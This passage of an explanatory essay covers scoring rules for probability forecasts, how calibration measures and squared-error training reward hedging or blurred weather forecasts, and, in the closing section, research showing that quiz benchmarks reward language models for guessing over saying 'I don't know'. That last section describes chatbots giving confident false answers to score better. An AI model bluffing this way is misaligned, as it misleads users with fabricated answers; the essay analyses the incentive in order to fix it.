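All three are penalties, so lower is better. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%. If they forecast 70%, their expected linear penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42. If they forecast 100%, they have a 30% chance of a penalty of 1 and otherwise no penalty, so their expected penalty is only 0.30.

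| Stated chance of rain | Linear | Brier | Logarithmic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% (honest) | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

If a forecaster believes the probability is q and forecasts p, the expected linear penalty is q + p(1 − 2q). This is a straight line in p, so the best forecast is 100% if q is above one half and 0% if it is below. The linear score therefore turns probability forecasts back into yes-or-no forecasts judged by percent correct, and for tornadoes the best answer is again almost always "no".

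If a forecaster believes an event has probability q and states p, the expected Brier penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. But small departures from honesty raise the expected penalty very little. Someone who believes 70% and says 75% adds only 0.0025.

Brier's original version adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern score. In his example of ten forecasts, it rained three times and the forecaster scored 0.19. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

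### Proper scores

Brier's score encouraged honesty, but he had no general name for the property. According to Jolliffe and Stephenson, the theory developed in the late 1960s. Allan Murphy and Edward Epstein wrote about hedging in probability forecasts in 1967, and the concept of a proper score goes back at least to a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Murphy. A score is proper if stating their true belief gives forecasters the best expected result, and strictly proper if any other forecast gives a worse one.

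The distinction matters because a score that gives every forecast 0 is proper, though not strictly, and cannot distinguish good forecasts from bad ones. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper, as are infinitely many others.

Converting a proper score into a skill score can make it improper. The Brier skill score is 1 − B/B_ref, where B is the forecaster's Brier score and B_ref is the Brier score of a reference forecast, usually a constant forecast of the base rate. If the base rate comes from earlier records, B_ref is a fixed number and the skill score is still proper. But people usually take the base rate from the sample they are scoring. B_ref then depends on the outcomes, and the skill score can again reward hedging.

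Suppose a sample has four days. The forecaster is certain of rain on the first and of dry weather on the second and third, and puts the chance of rain on the fourth at 50%. If the fourth day is dry, the sample's base rate is 1/4 and B_ref is 1/4 × 3/4, or 3/16. If it rains, the base rate is 1/2 and B_ref is 1/4. The same squared error therefore lowers the skill score by a third more if the day is dry, because it is divided by a smaller B_ref. Saying 43% instead of 50% maximizes the expected skill score, raising it from 0.708 to 0.714.

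The incentive to hedge nearly disappears in larger samples. If the sample has 100 days and 25 of the other 99 are rainy, the best forecast to state is 49.4%. In *Hedging and skill scores for probability forecasts* (1973), Murphy similarly found that rescaling each forecast separately could encourage a lot of hedging, but that rescaling a whole collection generally encouraged only a little. With 100 or more forecasts, the score for the whole collection was approximately strictly proper.

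### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

Murphy also showed, in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), how to split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate these components, one first groups forecasts by their stated probability. Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probability and how often the event followed, so a low value is good. Resolution is the average squared gap between those observed frequencies and the base rate. A high value is good because it means the event was more common after some forecasts than others. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, and forecasters cannot change it.

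Finley's tornado forecasts show why the split is useful. We can first read his "tornado" as 100% and his "no tornado" as 0%, then replace these numbers with how often tornadoes followed each forecast, 28% and 0.9%. The table gives total squared errors over the 2,803 forecasts, and dividing a total by 2,803 gives the Brier score.

| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
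| Finley, as 100% and 0% | 52.0 | 7.1 | 50.1 | 95.0 |
| Finley, as 28% and 0.9% | 0 | 7.1 | 50.1 | 43.0 |
| Always 0% | 0.9 | 0 | 50.1 | 51.0 |
| Always 1.8% (the base rate) | 0 | 0 | 50.1 | 50.1 |

The first row scores worse than both constant forecasts, as Finley did on percent correct. The second row scores better than both, although it uses no new information about the weather. Finley's forecasts scored worse only because of the reliability term. Weather researchers Zhu and Ebert explain that statistical correction afterwards can in principle always fix reliability, but doesn't improve resolution. The correction here favors Finley because it uses the outcomes themselves, whereas a working forecaster would have to estimate the 28% from an earlier season.

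A forecaster who always says 1.8% is perfectly reliable, because tornadoes follow 1.8% of the time. But the forecast is the same for every district on every day, so nobody could use it to decide when to take shelter. It earns no credit for resolution in the Brier score, but it would get a perfect score if only reliability were measured.

Brier had noticed this too. In a set of 85 rain forecasts, it rained after only half of those that gave rain a chance of 80% or more. He advised the forecaster to adjust the scale, but warned that good agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies doesn't show how useful the forecasts are. That also depends on how often the forecaster gives probabilities away from the middle of the scale.

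### Expected calibration error

AI researchers usually call reliability "calibration", and a common measure of it is the expected calibration error. To compute it, they group a model's answers by stated probability, take the absolute gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency in each group, and average the gaps, weighting larger groups more. The measure has no resolution term, so a model that always states the base rate gets a nearly perfect score.

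In finite samples, a constant forecast can even score better than the true probabilities. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider cases whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest forecaster who knows every probability almost never states the same number twice. Each group of cases with the same forecast then contains only one case, so its observed frequency is 0 or 1 and differs from the forecast by at least 1/3. With 1,000 cases, the honest forecaster's expected error works out at 0.48, compared with about 0.013 for a forecaster who always says 50%.

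The usual remedy is to group similar probabilities into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* that this reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If 1,000 true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and there are ten bins, the honest forecaster can expect an error of about 0.03, and the one who always says 50% can expect about 0.01. The honest forecaster's error is larger because the forecasts are split among ten bins of 100 cases, each with its own random error. The constant forecast puts all 1,000 cases in one bin, where most of the random errors cancel.

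Hartline and colleagues prove a stronger result for all the calibration measures known before theirs. Replacing a forecaster's probabilities with their average never increases the measured error, whatever the outcomes. So a developer who picks the model with the lowest calibration error may pick one that discards information.

### Calibration measures that reward honesty

Haghtalab and colleagues, in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024), proposed that a calibration measure should be truthful, meaning that forecasters who know the true probabilities minimize their expected error by stating them. This is the same as being proper, but applied to a whole set of forecasts. They added that truthfulness isn't enough, since a measure that always equals 0 is truthful. A useful measure should also approach 0 for calibrated forecasts as the sample grows, and stay above 0 for miscalibrated ones.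 The Brier score fails this test because it still penalizes perfectly calibrated forecasts for uncertainty, however large the sample.

Hartline and colleagues found the first measure that is exactly truthful and also passes. It works as follows:

1. Pick a dividing line between 0 and 1 at random, and split the forecasts into those below it and those above it.
2. In each group, add up the stated probabilities minus the outcomes, and square the total.
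3. Add the two squares and divide by the square of the number of forecasts.
4. Average the result over all possible dividing lines.

The important change is that the formula does not divide each group's squared total error by the size of the group. For 100 fair coin tosses, each with an honest forecast of 50%, the total of forecast minus outcome has an expected square of 25. If we split the tosses into ten groups of ten, each group has an expected square of 2.5, and these again add up to 25, so merging the groups gains nothing. The ordinary squared calibration error does divide by group size, which gives 0.25 for one group of 100 and 2.5 for ten groups of ten, so merging the groups appears to reduce the error tenfold.

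The new measure no longer rewards forecasters for ignoring the evidence, but it penalizes them very little for doing so. In the example with probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3, the expected error for 1,000 cases is 0.000241 for the honest forecaster and 0.000250 for the one who always says 50%. Random variation in either number is larger than the difference between them. The Brier scores would be 0.241 and 0.250, a difference about three times its random variation. The new measure is therefore a good test of calibration but a poor way to choose the more informative of two calibrated models.

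Lu and colleagues extended the method to problems with more than two possible answers and tested it on image classifiers that sort photos into 100 categories. When the number of bins changed from 2,000 to 5, the relationship between calibration and predictive quality reversed under the ordinary measure but stayed broadly the same under the truthful measures. This is only a first test, because it compared many versions of one small model on one set of photos.

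Lu and colleagues also found that scoring a model's confidence, i.e. the probability it gives to its top answer, can reward naming a less likely answer. Suppose the true chances of three answers are 50%, 40% and 10%. A model could give the second answer 40% and the other two 30% each. Its stated confidence is correct, and its expected squared error is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. A model that reports the true chances would name the first answer and have a higher expected error of 0.25. They fix this by adding a small penalty for wrong answers.

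### Forecasts made one at a time

These repairs assume that the forecaster submits all the forecasts before seeing any outcomes. This holds for a fixed test set, but a weather forecaster learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast, and can use later forecasts to hide earlier errors.

Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, give an example with three equal blocks of days. Suppose each block has 100 days. The chance of rain is 50% every day in the first block, 0% in the second and 100% in the third. An honest forecaster says 50% throughout the first block and, if it rains on 54 of those days, has a small calibration error. A strategic forecaster also says 50% on eight of the days that are certain to be dry. It then rains on exactly 54 of the 108 days with a 50% forecast, so the expected calibration error is 0.

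Gokul and colleagues prove that no measure can rule out such tricks completely if it also has to separate calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts in large samples. An extreme case illustrates the proof: n days with a 50% chance of rain are followed by n days when rain is certain. The first n days have a small chance of all being dry. If they are, the honest forecaster has n forecasts of 50% with no rain, while a forecaster who says 50% on all 2n days looks perfectly calibrated, because it rained on half of them. This example assumes that the measure ignores the order of the days, but the full proof doesn't.

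Because such runs of luck are rare, the gain from dishonesty can be extremely small. Gokul and colleagues construct measures for which this gain shrinks almost exponentially as the number of forecasts grows, which is probably enough for practical purposes. They subtract an allowance for random error from an existing calibration measure and add a small amount of the Brier score.

Some measures have the opposite fault to the linear score and give forecasters a reason to exaggerate their uncertainty. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) shows this for U-calibration, which researchers designed for people who act on forecasts.

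### Proper or equitable, but not both

The Brier score gives some uninformative forecasts better scores than others. If it rains on 10% of days, the expected penalty is 0.09 for always forecasting 10% and 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. An equitable score would give both the same expected value, as it does for all constant and random forecasts. In 2008 Jolliffe and Stephenson proved that a large class of scores can't be both proper and equitable.

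A strictly proper score cannot be equitable. If a forecaster believes that today's chance of rain equals the base rate, a strictly proper score must give a better result, on average, for stating the base rate than for stating any other probability, while an equitable score must give the same average result for all of them.

Jolliffe and Stephenson's proof also covers scores that are proper but not strictly proper. It assumes that the score is additive, meaning that it averages separate penalties that each depend on one forecast and its outcome, and that it changes smoothly with the stated probability. Let S₁(p) be the penalty for stating p when the event occurs and S₀(p) the penalty when it doesn't, with slopes S₁′ and S₀′. Let r be the base rate, with 0 < r < 1.

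If a forecaster believes p, stating p must minimize the expected penalty, so its slope there is zero:

(1 − p) × S₀′(p) + p × S₁′(p) = 0

If the score is equitable, the expected penalty for always stating p is the same for every p, so its slope is zero everywhere:

(1 − r) × S₀′(p) + r × S₁′(p) = 0

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives (r − p) × (S₀′(p) − S₁′(p)) = 0, so the two slopes are equal whenever p differs from r. Substituting this into the first equation makes both slopes 0. Neither penalty then changes with the forecast, so no useful smooth, additive score meets both conditions.

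Jolliffe and Stephenson chose propriety over equitability, and an example from Taggart and Loveday supports that choice. In 2005, Fawcett and colleagues used an equitable score to evaluate forecasts of the probabilities that a season would be below, near or above normal. Suppose a forecaster believes these probabilities are 5%, 65% and 30%. Reporting them honestly gives an expected score of 0.10, where higher is better, while reporting a 100% chance of "above normal" gives 0.16.

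### Where the theorem doesn't apply

The theorem does not cover yes-or-no forecasts, for which the Peirce score is equitable. It also does not cover the Brier skill score when the base rate comes from the sample, because each penalty then depends on all the outcomes. Jolliffe and Stephenson suspected that the two properties conflict in that case too, but they had no proof.

Without the assumption of smoothness, a score for probability forecasts can be both proper and equitable. Taggart and Loveday constructed one by letting the penalty jump at the base rate. In effect, their score treats every forecast above the base rate as a warning and applies the fixed-risk penalty. If the base rate is 10%, the penalty is 0.9 for a miss and 0.1 for a false alarm, so always warning and never warning both have an expected penalty of 0.09. A forecaster who believes the chance is above 10% does best by forecasting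 any value above 10%. An honest forecast therefore never has a worse expected penalty than a dishonest one, but forecasts of 11% and 99% get the same penalty.

### The best unskilled forecast

When a score is not equitable, uninformative forecasts get different scores, so a system can beat one while losing to another. Weather services often run a model many times from slightly different starting points and use the share of runs that predict rain as the probability. In an earlier talk, *Incompatibility of equitability and propriety for the Brier score*, Jolliffe and Stephenson worked out how these runs would score if they were pure guesswork.

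If it rains on 20% of days and each of ten runs predicts rain at random 20% of the time, the expected Brier score is 0.176. Always saying 20% scores 0.160. Relative to that constant forecast, the random runs have a skill of −0.10, so a real system with a little skill could also get a negative score. Müller and colleagues suggested in 2005 that the reference should be a random set of runs of the same size. This is fairer to small sets, but it would give a forecaster who always says 20% a positive skill of 0.09.

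Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest that a system should have to beat the best score that any unskilled forecast could get. For the Brier score and other strictly proper scores, the best unskilled forecast is to state the base rate every time. For other scores it may be different. On the linear score, for example, it is to say 0% every day if rain falls on fewer than half of days. Test designers therefore have to work out the best unskilled forecast for the score they use. Jolliffe and Stephenson also offer the simpler option of dropping the word "skill" and comparing the plain scores of competing systems.

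Clayton's objection of 1889 applies here too, since nobody knows the sample's base rate in advance. In Brier's ten-forecast example, the best constant forecast was 30% because it rained three times. A forecaster using long-term records might have said 20% every time and scored 0.44 instead of 0.42. Brier's forecaster has a skill of 0.57 against the 20% reference and 0.55 against the 30% one.

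## AI weather models: blurred forecasts that win on squared error

The first AI weather models, such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast, produce a single number for each place rather than a probability forecast, which can express doubt about where a storm will go. Their developers trained them on decades of past weather, mostly from ERA5, to minimize the squared error of their forecasts. To forecast further ahead, a model uses its own output as the next starting point, typically in six-hour steps. These models match or beat the leading physics-based forecasts on many standard scores, but their maps are smoother than real weather, and the smoothing improves their scores.

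### The double penalty

Suppose a storm of strength 10 will hit either cell A or cell B, with equal chance, and the score is the squared error added up over the two cells.

| Forecast | Storm hits A | Storm hits B | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 in A, 0 in B | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| No storm | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 in both | 50 | 50 | 50 |

When a forecaster picks the wrong cell, missing the real storm adds 100 to the squared error, and predicting one that never came adds another 100. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. Spreading the storm evenly across the possible cells halves the expected error of picking one, as it did for the rain over ten towns. With more than two possible cells, forecasting no storm also has a lower expected error than picking one.

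In general, if the possible outcomes have an average of m, the expected squared error of forecasting x is

(x − m)² + variance of the outcomes

The forecaster can't change the variance, so forecasting the average always gives the lowest expected squared error, even when the average can't happen, like a storm of strength 5 in both cells.

Small features are affected most because a small shift can put them in entirely the wrong place. An approximate formula in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) gives a 50 km position error a penalty 1,600 times as large for waves about 200 km long as for waves about 8,000 km long.

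Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, work out how much smoothing is best. Let the real pattern have a standard deviation of 1, the forecast a standard deviation of s, and the correlation between them be ρ. The expected squared error is

s² + 1 − 2sρ

The error is lowest when s equals ρ. If the correlation is 0.5, a forecast at half strength has an error of 0.75, while a forecast at full strength has an error of 1, the same as a forecast with no pattern.

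When researchers tracked the training of a coarse version of GraphCast, the model first heavily smoothed its forecasts of waves about 400 km long, then restored some of the detail as it got better at predicting it. The strength of the forecast waves stayed close to their correlation with the real ones.

### How much detail disappears

Researchers measure blurring with a spectrum, which splits a weather map into waves of different lengths and shows how much variation each length contributes. Although GraphCast's grid points are about 28 km apart, Subich and colleagues found that its five-day forecasts were already missing a quarter of the variation at wavelengths of about 1,250 km. In *FastNet* (2025), which tests another AI model, training on squared error blurred forecasts at all wavelengths shorter than about 4,000 km, and the blurring got worse the further ahead the model forecast.

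A physics-based model simulates one possible course of the weather, so this cause of smoothing does not apply to it. *GOES-East full-disk AI nowcasting of cloud evolution in observation space* (2026) compares AI and physics-based cloud forecasts one and three hours ahead. The AI models smoothed more at three hours than at one, mainly at scales below 100 km, while the physics-based model's spectrum hardly changed.

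For example, GraphCast's five-day forecast of Hurricane Ian in 2022 placed the storm within about 125 km of its true position but made it unrealistically weak. The model accurately predicts the winds that steer a hurricane, which extend over thousands of kilometers, but it blurs the hurricane itself, which is much smaller.

### Who forecasts records better?

Blurred forecasts should also miss extremes. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared GraphCast and two other AI models with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. They used about 163,000 heat records, 33,000 cold records and 53,000 wind records from 2020. A record was any value beyond the 1979–2017 extreme for that grid cell and month, so one heatwave could produce many. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated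 how extreme they were. HRES had smaller errors on the records at nearly all lead times, although most of the AI models were better across all days.

Scoring only the days with records creates the forecaster's dilemma, because it ignores false alarms. Zhang and colleagues knew this and added tests that count them, which HRES also won. But Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, found that the ranking depends heavily on the score. They used forecasts for 2022 and compared all the models with the same reference data. For every 100 heat records that occurred, their published rates give these errors:

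| | Missed records | False alarms | All errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HRES | 47 | 99 | 146 |
| GraphCast | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82 | 18 | 100 |
| Aurora | 73 | 11 | 84 |
| Never forecasting a record | 100 | 0 | 100 |

On percent correct, HRES would score lower than a forecast that never predicts a record, just as Finley's forecasts scored lower than never predicting a tornado. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather would score only slightly higher than never predicting a record. For someone who acts on these forecasts, HRES is a better choice than Aurora if a miss does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm.

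When Biegert and colleagues measured squared error only on days with records, HRES generally came first. When they used a threshold-weighted version that covers every day, Aurora generally came first and HRES came last at longer lead times. This version is biased too, because it can penalize a false alarm more than a missed record. If the old record is 40 degrees, a forecast of 39 before a day of 41 gets a penalty of 1, while a forecast of 41 before a day of 39 gets a penalty of 3. The differences between models were much smaller after the researchers statistically recalibrated each model's forecasts. All the models seemed to contain roughly the same information about records, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind.

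### Blurring or a failure to extrapolate?

Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI models have trouble predicting anything beyond the range of their training data. One of their main reasons was that the models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record.

In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) reply that even a perfect forecast of the average can show this pattern. Suppose temperatures follow a bell curve and half of their variance is predictable. For days that turn out 8 degrees above normal, the forecasts average 4 degrees above normal. For days that turn out 12 degrees above, they average 6, so the shortfall grows from 4 to 6 degrees.

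This weakens the case for an extrapolation problem, but it doesn't explain why HRES did better. If a physics-based run were a fair random draw from the possible outcomes, it would fall short by the same amount on average and have extra random error. In the storm example, if we score only the cell that the storm hits, forecasting 5 in both cells gives a squared error of 25, while forecasting 10 in one cell and 0 in the other gives 50 on average, so sharpness alone doesn't improve the score. Forecasting 10 in both cells gives an error of zero, which is the forecaster's dilemma again.

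HRES forecast about 50% too many heat records in 2022, which would have helped it. But it forecast cold and wind records about as often as they occurred, so overforecasting doesn't explain its lead there. That lead may come partly from real skill and partly from the reference data, which Biegert and colleagues say slightly favor HRES because the same forecasting system helped produce them.

Van Velthoven and colleagues checked this with forecasts for 2020. For temperature records, the AI models' two-day forecasts had smaller errors than those of HRES when measured against ERA5, but larger errors when measured against HRES's own starting data. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors against either reference. The evidence for a real weakness in these AI models is therefore stronger for wind than for heat or cold.

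### Scoring strength and position separately

A benchmark can avoid rewarding blurred forecasts by using a different score, as WeatherBench 2 does for rain with SEEPS. But a model that developers have trained on squared error will still produce them. Subich and colleagues changed the training score instead. For waves of a given length, let a be their strength in the forecast, b their real strength, and c the correlation between the two patterns. The squared error is then

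(a − b)² + 2ab(1 − c)

The first part penalizes waves of the wrong strength, and the second penalizes waves in the wrong position. The fault is that weakening the forecast also reduces the second part, because a appears in it. Subich and colleagues replaced ab with whichever is larger, a² or b²:

(a − b)² + 2 × max(a², b²) × (1 − c)

If the real waves have a strength of 1 and the correlation is 0.5, the two scores compare as follows:

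| Strength of the forecast waves | Squared error | Adjusted score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The model now scores best by forecasting features at full strength, even though it still can't predict their positions well. Retraining GraphCast this way took about 26 days on a single graphics processor, compared with about a year to train a similar model from scratch. The retrained model could realistically represent waves as short as 160 km, down from 1,250 km. Its forecasts of tropical cyclones in the summer of 2022 no longer weakened the storms as lead time increased, and its position errors stayed the same.

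At scales below 160 km, the longer forecasts had too much variation, which was presumably noise. Sharper forecasts can also be less accurate at individual points. In *Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models* (2026), a similar repair restored the missing detail and generally improved a score that allows for small shifts in position, but the model trained on squared error was still slightly more accurate at individual weather stations.

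### Forecasting several possible storms

The other fix is to produce an ensemble, a set of different forecasts for the same day. Each forecast can then show a storm at full strength, and the differences between the forecasts show how uncertain the storm's position is.

GenCast does this by diffusion. The model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a weather map remains, as *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) explains. Each new sample of noise produces a new ensemble member. Training still uses squared error to measure how well the model removes noise, but the finished map is one possible outcome, not the average of all possible outcomes. *GenCast* reports that the model did better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 targets.

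Other developers train the ensemble directly on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). This is the score that compares the forecast chance of exceeding each threshold with what happened. For an ensemble, it is equal to

average distance from the members to the outcome − ½ × average distance between members

where the second average covers all pairs, including each member paired with itself. Lower is better. If all the members are identical, the second term is 0 and the score is simply the absolute error.

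Here are the results for the storm example, added up over both cells:

| Forecast | Squared error | CRPS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 in A, 0 in B | 100 | 10 |
| No storm | 100 | 10 |
| 5 in both | 50 | 10 |
| Half the members put the storm in A, half in B | 50 for the members' average | 5 |

For the last forecast, the members in each cell are on average 5 away from the outcome and 5 away from each other, so the score is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 per cell. The blurred forecast no longer has an advantage over picking one cell, and the honest ensemble beats both. This follows from the CRPS being a proper score, since forecasting "5 in both" amounts to claiming certainty about a storm of strength 5, which doesn't match what any forecaster believes.

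ECMWF trained its model AIFS-CRPS in this way. Lang, Alexe and colleagues report in *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) that the model's ten-day forecasts were not visibly blurred, unlike those of the version trained on squared error. For most variables above the surface, it scored 5–20% better than the physics-based ensemble. It did worse on rain toward the end of its 15-day range and in the stratosphere.

### A loophole for pairs

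Training with large ensembles takes a lot of computing, so the sharper version of AIFS-CRPS learned from only two members at a time. The ordinary CRPS penalizes small ensembles for their size, and researchers usually correct this with a "fair" version that leaves out each member's zero distance to itself when averaging the distances between members. But *DLESyM-Ocean* (2026) points out that, with two members, the fair version gives a perfect score whenever the outcome lies between them. If the temperature turns out to be 20 degrees, forecasts of 19 and 21 score 0, and so do forecasts of 0 and 40.

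A pair that always forecast 0 and 40 would therefore beat an honest pair. AIFS-CRPS can't coordinate its members this way because each starts from its own random noise. If each member forecast 0 or 40 at random, the two would match half the time and the average score would be 10.

Even with the fair score, if one of the two members matches the outcome exactly, the other can take any value without affecting the score, so training doesn't correct it. Lang and colleagues therefore mixed 95% of the fair score with 5% of the ordinary score. With this mix, forecasts of 19 and 21 score 0.025, and forecasts of 0 and 40 score 0.5.

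### Right in each place, wrong as a map

Developers usually calculate the CRPS for each place separately and add up the results, so it doesn't measure whether a member's forecasts for different places are possible together. Suppose exactly one storm is coming, but half the members put a storm in both cells and the other half put no storm in either. No member can be right, but each cell still has a 50% chance of a storm, so the ensemble scores 5, the same as the honest ensemble.

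Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025), in *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model*, used sine waves in random positions to show that the CRPS was the same whether or not the forecast waves had the right length. They then split the maps of AIFS-CRPS into large and small features and scored each separately. Forecast skill stayed the same, and the maps lost some false small-scale variation that the original score had allowed. Training on the CRPS can therefore produce too much detail, whereas training on squared error produces too little.

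Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026) compared twelve training scores in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*. Every score that accounted for the size of weather features gave more realistic maps. The weight given to each size mattered at least as much as the method of accounting for size. They used small models and short training runs, so the results might differ for full-sized models. ECMWF's operational AI ensemble now uses the multi-scale score.

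### Do the ensembles predict records?

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared two AI ensembles' forecasts of heat in 2022 with those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. One was an operational version of GenCast and the other was WeatherNext 2, which its developers trained on the CRPS. Three days ahead, the AI ensembles' Brier scores for record heat were 21% and 24% better. Depending on lead time, 39–45% of records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–21% for the AI ensembles.

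Part of this gap was due to calibration. A standard statistical correction cut the physics-based ensemble's share of such records to 9–16%, but improved its Brier score by only 14%. The AI ensembles also did better against readings from 5,778 weather stations, but by a smaller margin, and about half of the records there were still hotter than every member.

The choice of reference data also affects the results. ERA5 contained about 623,000 records and ECMWF's operational analyses about 796,000, but only 317,000 appeared in both. The two AI ensembles lost most of their advantage when measured against ERA5.

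Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles, also for 2022. On a CRPS restricted to values beyond the old record, the AI ensembles scored 18–34% better than the physics-based ensemble for heat and 34–41% better for cold two days ahead. For wind, three scored 16–19% better and the fourth, a small version of GenCast, scored 29% worse. The gains shrank at longer lead times. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain on heat came from days without a record, when it gave records a lower probability than the physics-based ensemble did. Fewer false alarms are useful, but they don't show that the model predicts actual records better.

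### When an average is the right answer

Wessel and colleagues argue that a model trained on squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes, while a single physics-based run predicts one of them, so comparing the two does little to show which is better. The average is the right forecast for some purposes. If cells A and B drain into the same river, a forecast of 5 in each gives the correct total of 10, whichever cell the storm hits. A forecast of no storm has a worse squared error and gives a total of 0.

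But if a weather service issues warnings only for storms stronger than 8, a forecast of 5 never triggers one, so the blurred forecast has the same effect as always saying "no". Lowering the trigger to 4 would help here, but a forecast of 5 could also mean a certain moderate storm. An ensemble can distinguish that from a possible strong storm, but a single averaged map can't.

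## Fact quizzes for language models: always guessing and never answering

In November 2025, three popular chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, were asked "What does PGGB stand for?" Each gave a different wrong answer, and none said "I don't know". AI researchers call such confident, plausible falsehoods hallucinations. In their *Nature* article *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary quiz scores are one reason hallucinations persist. Most of the team worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

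### Why guessing never loses

On a typical fact quiz, a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If a model's best guess has a chance q of being right, guessing earns q points on average, so it is better than abstaining whenever q is above 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that some answer has a chance above 0 of being right if the list of plausible answers is finite and the grader accepts at least one of them.

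Suppose a model takes a quiz on the birthdays of 1,000 people it has no information about. Guessing a random date for each person earns 2.7 points on average and produces about 997 false statements. Abstaining every time avoids the false statements but earns no points.

Accuracy favored always forecasting "no tornado" because that forecast was usually correct. On a quiz, the same score favors answering every question, since "I don't know" never counts as correct.

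The false answers start earlier, when a model learns to predict the next word of existing text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage produces errors even if the text contains none, because some facts follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Later training can reduce these errors, partly by teaching the model to abstain, but a model that abstains also misses the points it would have earned from lucky guesses.

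To see how common this kind of scoring is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four well-known leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know", including tests of graduate-level science and software repair. The exception was WildBench, where AI graders mark replies to real users out of 10. Under its grading instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so an invented answer may still score higher than "I don't know".

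One of the nine, Humanity's Last Exam, also reports calibration error. This doesn't solve the problem, because a model that gets every question wrong and gives each answer 0% confidence has perfect calibration.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and one of the leaderboards stopped updating in 2025. Tests that reward abstention existed, some of them in the same collections, but the main leaderboards did not include them.

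### Two models with similar knowledge

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues gave it to two OpenAI models, first in the usual form and then with a note that the model should guess if unsure, because only correct answers earn credit.

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini, usual form | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, usual form | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
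| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Accuracy in its usual form ranks o4-mini first, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. A small penalty for each wrong answer, anything above about 0.08 points, would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

Abstaining also made sense for GPT-5-mini. Telling it to guess raised its share of right answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9 points, so only about 9% of the extra answers were right. Without that instruction, 43% of the answers it gave were right.

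### How a penalty sets the threshold

If a wrong answer loses L points, a right one earns 1 and abstaining earns 0, the expected score for answering is

q − L × (1 − q)

This is above 0 when q is greater than L/(1 + L).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

On a multiple-choice test with four options, a penalty of 1/3 for each wrong answer gives blind guessing the same expected score as never answering. A blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so it earns 1/4 − 3/4 × 1/3 = 0 on average. With a larger penalty, never answering scores better. Equitable scores are likewise designed to give such empty strategies equal scores. At a penalty of 1/3, the threshold equals the success rate of blind guessing, just as the threshold for the Peirce score equals the base rate.

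One can also leave wrong answers at 0 and give partial credit for abstaining. A credit of t = L/(1 + L) creates the same incentive, so a penalty of 3 is equivalent to giving "I don't know" 75% of a point. To convert such a score s back to the version with a penalty, Kalai and colleagues calculate

(s − t) / (1 − t)

This is the formula for a skill score, with a model that never answers as the reference.

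Error penalties are an old idea. Kalai and colleagues cite a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow but don't mention Peirce, whose 1884 profit formula uses the same arithmetic, with a gain of 1 for each hit and a loss of L for each false alarm. They borrow the statistician Philip Dawid's analogy with a rain forecaster, but use it to explain calibration, not penalties.

### Stating the penalty in the question

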